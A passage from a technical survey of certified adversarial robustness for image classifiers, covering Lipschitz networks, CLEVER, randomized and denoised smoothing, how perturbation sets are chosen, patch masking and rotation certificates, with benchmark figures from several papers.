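The methods above analyze the network afresh around every image. A Lipschitz network instead has a limit on its sensitivity that holds everywhere, so one ordinary forward pass is enough for a certificate. The logits $Z$ have Lipschitz constant $L$ if, for any two inputs,

$$\|Z(x') - Z(x)\|_2 \;\le\; L\,\|x' - x\|_2$$

An attacker does best to lower the top logit and raise its rival by the same amount $d$. The logits then move a distance of $\sqrt{2}\,d$, and the margin shrinks by $2d$, which is $\sqrt{2}$ times as much. The label therefore cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

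$$r = \frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

A large margin is weak evidence of robustness if $L$ is unknown. Brau and colleagues plot an ordinary network's margin around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin starts at 10.2 and falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. For a Lipschitz network, the certificate guarantees the prediction on the same image up to a distance of about 0.24.

For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, $L$ is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. ReLU never stretches anything, so its constant is 1. Multiplying all the layers' constants gives a valid $L$ for the network. In the small network, the only matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and it stretches every vector by $\sqrt{2}$. With a margin of 1, the certified radius is $1/(\sqrt{2} \cdot \sqrt{2}) = 0.5$. The nearest point where the label changes is (1, 0), which is 0.5 away, so this certificate could not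 be larger.

The bound is exact here because the matrix scales all directions equally. Suppose instead that one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they leave every vector unchanged, so the pair has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but each layer has a constant of 2 and the product is 4. After ten such pairs the product is over a million, and the certified radius is less than a millionth of what the true constant would give.

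Orthogonal matrices avoid this mismatch. They only rotate or reflect vectors, so they preserve length. However many of them a network chains together, the product of their constants is 1, which is the exact constant for the whole chain. ReLU would still lose some of the sensitivity because it erases small changes to negative numbers, so designers often replace it with absolute values or sorting, which preserve the length of small changes almost everywhere.

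Ordinary training would soon make the matrices non-orthogonal. Brau and colleagues describe three remedies:

- A penalty in the loss pulls the matrices back towards orthogonality, but leaves them only approximately orthogonal.
- A formula computes an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained parameters. This is exact for many designs, but training has to evaluate the formula in every layer at every step.
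- The optimizer itself moves only from one orthogonal matrix to another.

The network also needs large margins, because small margins give correct certificates with radii too small to be of much use. A common training loss subtracts $\sqrt{2}\,L\varepsilon$ from the correct logit before applying cross-entropy, so the loss is low only when the correct class leads by enough to certify the prediction at radius $\varepsilon$.

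### LipNeXt

Lipschitz networks used to be small, often with fewer than 32 million weights, and did poorly on ImageNet. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled them to two billion by having the optimizer stay among the orthogonal matrices. Each training step multiplies a matrix $X$ by a small rotation,

$$X \leftarrow X \exp(A), \qquad \exp(A) \approx I + A + \tfrac{1}{2}A^2$$

where $A$ equals minus its own transpose, which makes $\exp(A)$ a rotation. The short approximation works because large networks need small training steps. Its errors build up slowly, so after every pass through the data the optimizer replaces each matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one.

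Image networks usually also use convolutions, which combine each pixel with its neighbors. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel preserves all lengths only if it has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and change its sign. They therefore replaced convolutions with a one-position shift of some channels, and used orthogonal matrices before and after the shift to mix the channels.

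The table compares LipNeXt with the best earlier Lipschitz network reported in the same paper. The CIFAR-10 networks trained on both real and generated images.

| Data | ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 | 92.7% | 68.6% | 67.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% | 54.5% |
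| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 14.2% |

The two ImageNet rows come from separately trained networks, one for each radius. At 36/255, the earlier network had 86 million weights and used generated images in training, while LipNeXt had two billion weights and used no generated images. Without generated images, the earlier design reached 37.6%, so the new method's improvement is probably larger than the half-point gain.

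The certified radii are small. An ℓ2 distance of 36/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each pixel value by about two thirds of one brightness level. At three times that distance, certified accuracy is 26 percentage points lower.

Larger networks and training sets can raise certified accuracy, within limits. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, but doubling its depth from 64 to 128 layers did not help. Without generated images in the training set, enlarging the CIFAR-10 network from 64 to 256 million weights lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%, because the network overfitted. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% certified accuracy, so further gains soon require very large training sets.

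No later deterministic method seems to have reported better figures. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports 41.1% on ImageNet at radius 1, but its network is randomized, so the figure is not directly comparable. Its proof also includes the doubtful claim that a stack of blocks, each with a Lipschitz constant of 2, still has a constant of 2, although two such blocks in a row can magnify a change in the input fourfold.

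Zhang, Zhu and colleagues name Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing, which certifies a classifier by adding random noise to its input, as the current leading methods for certifying robustness to ℓ2 changes. Lipschitz networks take far less computation to run, but they exclude standard attention layers, which have no finite Lipschitz constant. Attention applies weights to the same input it computes them from, so its sensitivity grows without limit as the input grows. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN can still handle attention because they need a bound only within one perturbation set. Researchers have built attention layers with a bounded Lipschitz constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. All these certificates also assume exact arithmetic, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point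 Execution* (2026) warns that rounding can make a certificate false.

### CLEVER, an estimate of a bound

A product of layer constants is a very loose bound on an ordinary network's sensitivity, so Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, estimated the sensitivity from samples instead. To compute their score, called CLEVER, they take the gradient of the margin at random points near an image and use extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the largest gradient in the whole neighborhood. Dividing the margin by this estimate gives a distance within which the label should not change. The method applies to any classifier and needs no attack.

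On the small network, every gradient of the margin near (1, 0.5) has length 2, so the score is 0.5, which is correct.

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows that the estimate fails easily. Its counterexample adds a step before the network that rounds each input value up to the next multiple of 1/255. This barely changes the predictions or the distance to the nearest adversarial example. But the rounded function is flat between its jumps, so every sampled gradient is zero, and CLEVER scores the network as if it were constant and therefore extremely robust. The same gradient masking made PGD fail against defenses that round their input.

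CLEVER is meant only for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, which a function with jumps lacks. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep ramp. If a ramp takes up a millionth of each step, a thousand random samples will almost certainly miss all the ramps, and the score is still far too high. A true Lipschitz bound has to account for the ramps, which would multiply $L$ by a million and shrink the certified radius from 0.5 to 0.0000005. That radius is valid but too small to be useful. Interval bounds do not depend on gradients, and the rounding barely changes them. At a limit of 0.1, they still guarantee a margin of 0.6.

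Goodfellow objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". The failure can also happen unintentionally, for example when a saturated unit's gradient rounds to zero. CLEVER does not detect this, so a user who gets a high score cannot tell whether the network is robust or has masked gradients.

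## Certificates from random noise

CLEVER failed because a limited number of samples can miss the steepest point near an image. Randomized smoothing also samples the neighborhood of an image, but to measure a probability, which statistics can bound from samples in a way that it can't bound a maximum. It takes any classifier $f$, called the base classifier, adds Gaussian noise $\eta$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every input number, and returns the class that $f$ chooses most often:

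$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\big[f(x+\eta) = c\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The certificate applies to $g$, the smoothed classifier. The base classifier may remain as fragile as before.

### From privacy to robustness

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, took the idea from a method for protecting personal data. Differential privacy adds noise to computations on a database so that changing one record hardly affects the results. Lecuyer and colleagues treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. Suppose the noise guarantees that a change of size $L$ can multiply a class's average score by at most $e^a$ and add at most a small constant $b$. The label of class $k$ is then safe within distance $L$ if

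$$\mathbb{E}[s_k] > e^{2a} \max_{i \neq k} \mathbb{E}[s_i] + (1+e^a)\,b$$

where $s_i$ is the score of class $i$. The factor $e^a$ counts twice because the attacker may lower the correct score and raise a rival's.

"Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy" put a small noise-adding network in front of Google's Inception classifier and certified 60% accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, the first certified result on that dataset. Accuracy on clean images fell by 8.5 percentage points.

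This bound was loose. If 99% of noisy copies get the same label at $\sigma = 0.5$, the bound certifies a radius of at most about 0.28. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved a radius of 1.16 for the same case, and showed that this is the largest radius anyone can prove from the 99% alone.

### The worst base classifier

The proof uses the worst case for $f$, given the classes it assigns to noisy copies of $x$. Suppose $f$ assigns class A to a share $p$ of these copies, and an attacker then moves the image by $\delta$, so the noisy copies center on $x + \delta$. Among all classifiers that give A a share $p$ around $x$, the worst case is the one that gives A the smallest share around $x + \delta$.

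To build it, compare how likely each point $z$ is under the two clouds of noise:

$$\frac{\text{density around } x+\delta}{\text{density around } x} = \exp\!\left(\frac{\delta^\top (z-x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The worst classifier has to label enough points A to reach the share $p$ around $x$. It picks the points with the lowest ratio, because they add least to A's share around $x + \delta$. The ratio depends only on how far $z$ lies in the direction of $\delta$, so these points fill one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. Picking points by this ratio is an application of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about choosing the best statistical test between two distributions.

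Let $\Phi(t)$ be the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ its inverse, so that $\Phi^{-1}(0.99) = 2.33$. The boundary must lie $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ beyond $x$ to give A its share $p$. Seen from the shifted image, it is closer by $\|\delta\|_2$, and A's share falls to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

Class A keeps its majority as long as this exceeds one half, which means

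$$\|\delta\|_2 < R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, $R$ is $0.5 \times 2.33 = 1.16$.

The formula is exact for the linear classifier with 3,072 weights of ±0.01 and a score of 0.5. At $\sigma = 0.5$, about 96.4% of noisy copies keep their label, which gives a radius of 0.90, the actual distance to the decision boundary. Deep networks are usually less fragile than the worst case. When Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier, they fooled it on 17% of certified images at 1.5 times the certified radius and on 53% at twice the radius.

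### Why the weights don't help

The theorem assumes nothing about $f$, which may be a network of any size or even a random function. An attacker who reads the weights learns where $f$'s output changes. But the proof already covers the worst possible arrangement of those changes, so the attacker cannot use this knowledge to find an adversarial example for $g$ inside the radius.

Random resizing and padding, which Athalye and colleagues broke completely, offers no such protection. It can produce 12,528 versions of an image, which may have none in common with the versions of a slightly altered image, so a network can label the two sets entirely differently. Gaussian noise spreads continuously in every direction, so the noise distributions around nearby images overlap. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the distributions around two images that are 0.5 apart overlap by 62%, and $f$ gives a noisy image in the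 overlap the same label whichever original it came from. Expectation over transformation, the averaging attack that defeated earlier random defenses, estimates the same average behavior that the theorem bounds.

The proof relies on the usual white-box assumption that the attacker cannot predict the random draws. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski point out in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) that this requires no permanent secret, because the system draws fresh noise for every query.

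Smoothing is also closely related to Lipschitz networks. If $p(x)$ is the share of noisy copies of $x$ that the base classifier assigns to a given class, then $\Phi^{-1}(p(x))$ has a Lipschitz constant of $1/\sigma$. The noise thus limits the sensitivity of $g$ without restricting the weights.

### Prediction and certification

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it with two algorithms. The prediction algorithm classifies $n$ noisy copies of $x$ and compares the counts of the two most common classes. It abstains if a fair coin could plausibly have produced a split that uneven, and otherwise returns the most common class. The probability that it returns a class other than $g(x)$ is at most $\alpha$, usually 0.001.

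Certification needs more care, because it has to identify the leading class and measure its share:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common class.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh copies and count how many fall in that class.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound $\underline{p}$ that exceeds the true share with probability at most $\alpha$.
4. If $\underline{p}$ is above one half, return the class and the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$. Otherwise abstain.

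Even if every copy gets the same label, the lower bound is only $\alpha^{1/n}$, because a few dissenting copies might have turned up in a larger sample. This caps the radius. At $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, the caps are:

| Copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on $p$ | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

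Taking ten times as many samples adds only about 0.3 to the radius. Larger radii require a larger $\sigma$, which makes the pictures harder to classify.

Prediction takes much less computation than certification. With 100 noisy copies per image, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per image, classified 65% of images correctly and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

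An attacker can make the system abstain more often without leaving the certified radius. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$ as before, the radius is 1.16. For the worst base classifier, a change of length 1.1 reduces the correct class's share of the votes to about 55%. That is still a majority, but prediction with 100 copies requires at least 67 votes at $\alpha = 0.001$, so the system abstains about 99% of the time. Certified accuracy therefore describes $g$, while a running system that takes few samples may often abstain under attack. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the correct class keeps a clear lead.

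### ImageNet results

The base classifier must recognize noisy images, and ordinary networks do this badly. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained a ResNet-50 on images with added noise. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) avoids retraining the classifier by placing a custom-trained denoiser in front of it. The proof still applies because the denoiser and classifier together serve as $f$.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a publicly available diffusion model and used an off-the-shelf classifier. The diffusion model is trained on the same mixture of image and noise as in DiffPure, $\sqrt{a}\,x + \sqrt{1-a}\,\eta$, so they choose the step in its schedule where $(1-a)/a = \sigma^2$. Unlike DiffPure, the system takes a vote over thousands of noisy copies of the image, which allows a proof of robustness.

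It also removes all the noise in one step. Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers were more accurate on images denoised this way than on images denoised in many steps, probably because each extra step adds noise and destroys some information about the original. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also reports that the variance from extra steps lowers accuracy on clean images.

The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, with the same classifier's clean accuracy in parentheses:

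| ℓ2 radius | 2019, noise-trained network, 100,000 samples | 2022, diffusion denoiser, 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 71.1% (82.8%) |
| 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 54.3% (77.1%) |
| 2.0 | 19% (44%) | 29.5% (60.0%) |
| 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |

Each row uses the best of three noise levels, so no single classifier achieves a whole column. The 2019 figures come from 500 test images and the 2022 figures from 1,000, which leaves a standard error of about two percentage points or less. (One table in the 2019 paper credits the 19% at radius 2 to $\sigma = 0.5$. That cannot be right, since the cap there is 1.91, and the detailed results give $\sigma = 1$.)

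Better training had already raised the best result at radius 0.5 to 57% before 2022. The 2022 system gained a further 14 points, with help from extra training data and a much stronger classifier as well as the denoiser. At radius 3 it did worse than the best earlier method, which certified 23.4%. The smaller sample may have contributed, because at $\sigma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.001$ an image can be certified at that radius only if at most three of its 10,000 noisy copies get a label other than the most common one.

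Later work mostly adapts the classifier to the denoiser's mistakes. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, write the denoised image as

$$\hat{x} = x + \sigma\,(\eta - \hat\eta)$$

where $\eta$ is the true noise, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and $\hat\eta$ is the denoiser's estimate of it. The classifier therefore sees the original plus an error, and this error grows with $\sigma$. They search for noise that makes the resulting error as harmful as possible, using steps like those of PGD, and train the classifier on the results. They report the best certified accuracy to date on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

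The gain can come with lower clean accuracy, meaning accuracy without an attack. On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 0.5$, *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) compares its method with the 2022 method on the same small network. Certified accuracy at radius 1.5 rose from 15.6% to 23.4%, but clean accuracy fell from 75.0% to 68.8%.

### The cost of sampling

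Certifying one ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a consumer graphics card, the NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti. The 2022 system uses larger networks and takes 1.5 seconds per image on an A100, a data-center processor, in batches of 32. Processing 10,000 noisy copies would take about four hours if that figure is the time per copy, or about eight minutes if it is the time per batch.

Measuring certified accuracy requires this computation only once, on a test set, but a system that acts only on certified predictions must repeat it for every input. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to reduce the computation. Some methods allocate more samples to the images that need them, or use tighter confidence intervals. Another trains a model to predict the vote counts, which is faster but gives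 no formal guarantee.

Lin and colleagues' method runs the network once and approximates its inner layers by a linear function around the image. It uses this approximation to estimate how noise would spread the class probabilities, then samples from the estimated distribution, which takes little compute. On small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4, it was up to 494 times faster than ordinary smoothing.

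The result is described as a formal guarantee, but the sampling bound holds for the approximation of the network, not necessarily for the network itself. If the network began by rounding its input, for example, its gradient would be zero, and the formula would imply that the noise has no effect. CLEVER fails on the same kind of network.

Zargarbashi and colleagues accept a weaker guarantee. They replace the compute-intensive certificate with a quick test, such as whether the network's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold using a separate set of clean images so that, on average, at most a chosen share of future inputs pass the test even though an attacker has changed the label the network gives them. Because this limits only the average error rate, the rate may be higher for a particular class or kind of image.

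Their ImageNet experiment used a radius of 0.14 and allowed an error rate of 5%. Ordinary smoothing with 2,000 samples certified 70.1% of predictions, and the quick test certified 56.1%, with incorrect predictions included in both figures. The quick test took one pass through the network, plus 50 to choose the label. Running the full certificate only when the quick test failed raised the certified share to 72.4%, with an average of 829 passes per image.

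### ℓ∞ changes in large images

An ℓ2 certificate also covers ℓ∞ changes, but only smaller ones as images get larger. If an attacker changes each of $d$ numbers by $\varepsilon$, the ℓ2 distance is $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, whose square root is about 388. An ℓ2 radius of 1 therefore guarantees safety only for ℓ∞ changes up to 1/388, or about two thirds of a brightness level. On CIFAR-10, the same radius covers changes up to 4.6 levels. Covering the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 would require an ℓ2 radius of 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table above.

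A better proof cannot fix this for Gaussian noise. Cohen and colleagues showed that the set of changes Gaussian noise can certify from $p$ alone is exactly the ℓ2 ball. They suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other distances, but a simple example shows that changing the noise can help only a little for ℓ∞.

Suppose the noise is drawn independently for each of the image's $d$ numbers, from any distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the base classifier uses only the image's average brightness. Averaging reduces the noise's standard deviation to $\sigma/\sqrt{d}$. If the decision threshold is $2.33\,\sigma/\sqrt{d}$ above the image's average, about 99% of noisy copies get the original label. But an attacker who brightens every pixel by $\varepsilon$ moves the average by the full $\varepsilon$, so an $\varepsilon$ slightly above $2.33\,\sigma/\sqrt{d}$ is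 enough to reverse the majority. A certificate based only on the 99% figure must allow for this classifier. Covering an $\varepsilon$ of 4/255 on ImageNet would therefore require $\sigma = 2.6$, with pixel values scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

Larger images tolerate more noise. Cohen and colleagues point out that averaging each square of four pixels halves the noise, so doubling an image's side length lets it tolerate twice the $\sigma$ and doubles its ℓ2 radius. Since $\sqrt{d}$ also doubles, the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. In principle, a classifier could handle $\sigma = 2.6$ by averaging blocks of 7 by 7 pixels, but it would have to distinguish ImageNet's 1,000 classes using 32 by 32 thumbnails that still have noise of $\sigma = 0.37$.

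Lecuyer and colleagues encountered the same factor of $\sqrt{d}$. Their method extends to ℓ∞ changes in theory, but they concluded from their tests that a practical defense would need tighter bounds.

### Probabilistic or deterministic?

For ℓ2 changes, smoothing certifies more images than deterministic methods. At radius 1 on ImageNet, the 2019 system reached 37% certified accuracy without extra training data, and the 2022 system reached 54.3% with it. LipNeXt, the largest Lipschitz network, reached 22.4% in 2026. At the small radius of 0.14, Zargarbashi and colleagues measured 56.1% for smoothing with an ordinary ResNet, compared with 41.2% for LipNeXt. Cullen and colleagues add that smoothing works with almost any architecture and that its many passes can run in parallel.

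A Lipschitz network, however, needs only one pass, and its certificate has no sampling error. Brau and colleagues note that smoothing's two drawbacks compound each other, because greater confidence requires more computation. Hu and colleagues argue that smoothing is unsuitable where security is critical, because it takes thousands of passes per input and even a 0.1% rate of false certificates is too high.

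The 0.1% is $\alpha$, the highest probability that one run of the certification algorithm returns a radius that is too large. Because it applies to each run separately, the expected number of false certificates over 10,000 inputs is at most ten, and the algorithm does not identify them. The effect on a reported test score is small. With the correction formula from Cohen and colleagues, their 49% at radius 0.5 becomes at least 48% of the same 500 images, with 99.9% confidence.

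If each prediction has a 0.1% chance of returning the wrong class, an attacker who submits the same image 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. The designer can reduce this risk by choosing a smaller $\alpha$, the upper limit on the chance of error per prediction. If $\alpha$ is one in a billion, a million queries have at most a 0.1% chance of producing any error. But with 100 noisy copies of the image, the leading class then needs 81 votes instead of 67, so the system abstains more often.

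A smaller $\alpha$ has little downside in certification too. If all 100,000 copies agree at $\sigma = 0.5$, reducing $\alpha$ from 0.001 to one in a billion lowers the certified radius from 1.91 to 1.77. A false certificate means that the sample overestimated $p$, often only slightly, so an attack may still fail. Most of Cohen and colleagues' attacks failed even at 1.5 times the certified radius. Sampling error is therefore easier to reduce than the amount of computation, which remains the stronger argument for deterministic certificates in systems that must certify every input as it arrives.

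## Which changes to the input a certificate covers

A certificate holds no matter how much the attacker knows about the model's design and weights, or how they search for an adversarial example. But it assumes that the attacker can only choose the altered input from a perturbation set that the designers fixed in advance.

No proof technique can remove the need to assume a limited perturbation set. If the set contained every possible image, a certificate for one photograph of a cat would guarantee the answer "cat" for every image, and the classifier would be useless. A useful certificate therefore has to exclude some images, and an attacker can use any excluded image they are able to produce.

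### Converting between distances

Designers often prove robustness for one distance when the attacker's limit is in another. Part of the guarantee carries over, as it does from the ℓ2 certificates of randomized smoothing to ℓ∞ changes. Cullen and colleagues give the general rule. For images with $d$ numbers, a certificate with radius $r_p$ in the ℓp distance covers ℓq changes up to

$$r_q = \min\big(1,\; d^{\,1/q - 1/p}\big)\, r_p$$

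where $1/\infty$ counts as zero. For CIFAR-10, $d$ is 3,072 and its square root is about 55.4, which gives:

| Certificate | What it covers in the other distance |
|---|---|
| ℓ2 radius 36/255 | ℓ∞ changes up to 0.65/255 |
| ℓ2 radius 0.5 | ℓ∞ changes up to 2.3/255 |
| ℓ2 radius 1.74 | ℓ∞ changes up to 8/255 |
| ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | ℓ2 changes up to 8/255, or 0.031 |

Within an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, an attacker can change at most 1,296 of the 3,072 numbers by one level each, so the certificate does not cover changing all of them by one level. The value in the last row is so small because an ℓ2 attacker may put the whole change into a single number.

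On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of 1.74 to cover every change within the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. That is about four times the largest radius at which Hu and colleagues reported CIFAR-10 results for LipNeXt. An ℓ2 set of that size also includes many changes the ℓ∞ attacker can't make, such as turning a black pixel white, which has an ℓ2 distance of 1.73. The conversion is valid but wasteful, because the two sets have different shapes. Cullen and colleagues prefer certificates built for the threat model of interest.

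### Do real attackers make small changes?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that hardly any attacker needs to keep changes too small to notice. They sorted attackers by what they may submit:

| The attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes nobody can notice | No compelling example found |
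| A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | A pirated stream of a boxing match |
| Anything that does not look suspicious | A disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
| Anything with the required content or function | Spam, or malware that still runs |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Well over fifty defense papers assumed an attacker who receives a random test image and may change it only slightly. Real attackers can make larger changes. Pirates crop a video or film it off a television, and their viewers don't mind. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down.

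A certificate limited to small distances also leaves out some changes that people barely notice. If a white stroke 20 pixels tall and several pixels wide moves one pixel to the right on a black background, 20 pixels turn black and 20 turn white. The ℓ∞ distance is 1, the largest possible, and the ℓ2 distance is 6.3.

An attacker who can choose the input may not need to alter it. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. Defenses that lower clean accuracy make this attack easier. In Kaulen's tests, the CIFAR-10 network with the best certified accuracy at 8/255 misclassifies 43% of unaltered images.

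Gilmer and colleagues also tried two crude attacks on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which nobody had yet broken within its ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. In the first, they changed background pixels by any amount but kept the digit readable, and accuracy fell to 0%. In the second, they drew a line across the image at a random angle, without using the network's weights. Half the time, they found an error within six tries.

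Carlini and colleagues replied in 2019 that a model robust to small changes may still fail against realistic attacks, but that a model without this robustness almost certainly will. They also valued the precise definition, which lets researchers check each other's claims. The paper that introduced RobustBench likewise calls robustness to small changes "necessary but not sufficient". Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both the critique and the reply, so the two positions are closer than they may sound.

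The reply works when the realistic set contains the small changes, as it does for an attacker who may alter a picture in any way that keeps its content. It does not work for an attacker who can only put a sticker on a sign, because that attacker cannot add a faint pattern to the whole picture. A network could therefore fail the ℓ∞ test and still withstand stickers. There is also less reason now to hope that progress on small changes will carry over. Gilmer and colleagues observed that the best defenses had mostly optimized the ℓp measure directly and did not seem to generalize to other threat models.

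By 2026, though, there was a good example for the empty row in the table. Zhang and colleagues consider people who ask a vision-language model whether a news photograph is real. The deception works only if the photograph looks normal to the person asking, so the attacker does need a change that nobody notices. Even this attacker has more freedom than the standard test allows, because they can choose the starting picture and try several.

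### Patches

A sticker alters few pixels but may alter them completely. The perturbation set contains every image that matches the original outside one small region, wherever that region lies. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, certify predictions over this set by hiding parts of the image. For a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of an ImageNet picture, their formula gives 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels. The masks overlap so much that at least one of them hides the whole patch, wherever the attacker puts it. The system then takes up to three steps:

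1. It classifies the image under each mask. If all 36 labels agree, it returns that label.
2. If they don't, it takes each mask that gave a minority label and adds every mask in the set as a second one. If all the doubly masked images still get that minority label, it returns it.
3. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

The certificate requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every mask and every pair of masks, 666 masked images in total. When a mask hides the patch, the attacked image is identical to the clean image under the same mask. In step 1, the mask that hides the patch therefore gives the correct label, so the labels can't all agree on a wrong one. In step 2, a mask that gave a wrong label cannot have hidden the patch, but one of the second masks does hide it and gives the correct label, so the second masks can't all agree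 on the wrong label. Step 3 could fail only if the correct label were in the minority, but then step 2 would already have returned it.

Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1% of ImageNet test images against one square patch covering 2% of the picture, even if the attacker knows the whole procedure and can put anything in the patch. The best earlier method certified 26.0%. Clean accuracy was 83.9%, within one percentage point of the undefended network's.

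*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) drops the second round and uses more masks, so that every possible patch lies under at least $k$ of them. Its reported certified accuracy is up to 13.4 percentage points higher than PatchCleanser's. When the labels disagree, the system returns a class that appears exactly $k$ times. This rule needs some further condition to be safe, because the attacker influences the label under every mask that misses the patch and might make a wrong class appear exactly $k$ times too.

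Masks can also hide the part of the image that the classifier needs. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, ran PatchCleanser on German traffic signs with a patch covering 2.4% of the picture. It certified 1.7% of the signs with one normally trained network and 4.8% with another. A single mask can cover the digits of a speed limit, which makes signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same, and PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs with the smaller network. Training the networks on masked signs raised the overall certified shares to 53.5% and 60.0%.

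### Rotations and shifts

Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes most of its pixels, so an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ certificate is unlikely to cover the rotated image. The set of covered changes is more naturally defined by the few numbers that describe the transformation, such as the angle.

Some of these sets are small enough to check completely. An attacker who may shift a picture by up to three whole pixels in each direction has 7 × 7 = 49 versions to choose from, and running the network on all 49 shows whether any is misclassified. Rotation angles vary continuously, so they can't all be checked one by one. A verifier can instead split the angles into short intervals. For each interval, it computes the range of values that every pixel can take and passes those ranges through the network, as in interval bound propagation.

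Randomized smoothing also works, with noise on the angle instead of the pixels. The system rotates the picture by many random angles, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and returns the most common label. If the attacker has already turned the picture by $\theta$, the random angle simply adds to $\theta$, and the proof for Gaussian noise applies with the angle in place of the image. A label with share $p$ of the votes is safe as long as

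$$|\theta| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With $\sigma = 10°$ and 99% of the votes, the certified angle is about 23°. The angle is a single number, so the $\sqrt{d}$ factor that weakens ℓ∞ certificates for large images does not apply.

Digital rotations do not add up exactly. Each rotation estimates new pixel values from neighboring ones, so turning a picture twice by 10° gives a slightly different image from turning it once by 20°. A sound certificate has to bound this error as well. Li, Weber and colleagues did so in 2021 with a method called TSS, and reported 30.4% certified accuracy on ImageNet for rotations of up to 30° either way. Their certificate covers a flat picture turning in its own plane. Moving a camera around an object also changes the perspective and the lighting, so a certificate for that would need a different set of allowed changes.

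### Words and edits in text

Words, unlike pixels, cannot change by a tiny amount, so the simplest set for text lists permitted substitutes for each word, such as "movie" for "film". A 200-word review with five choices for each word has $5^{200}$ versions, a number with 140 digits.

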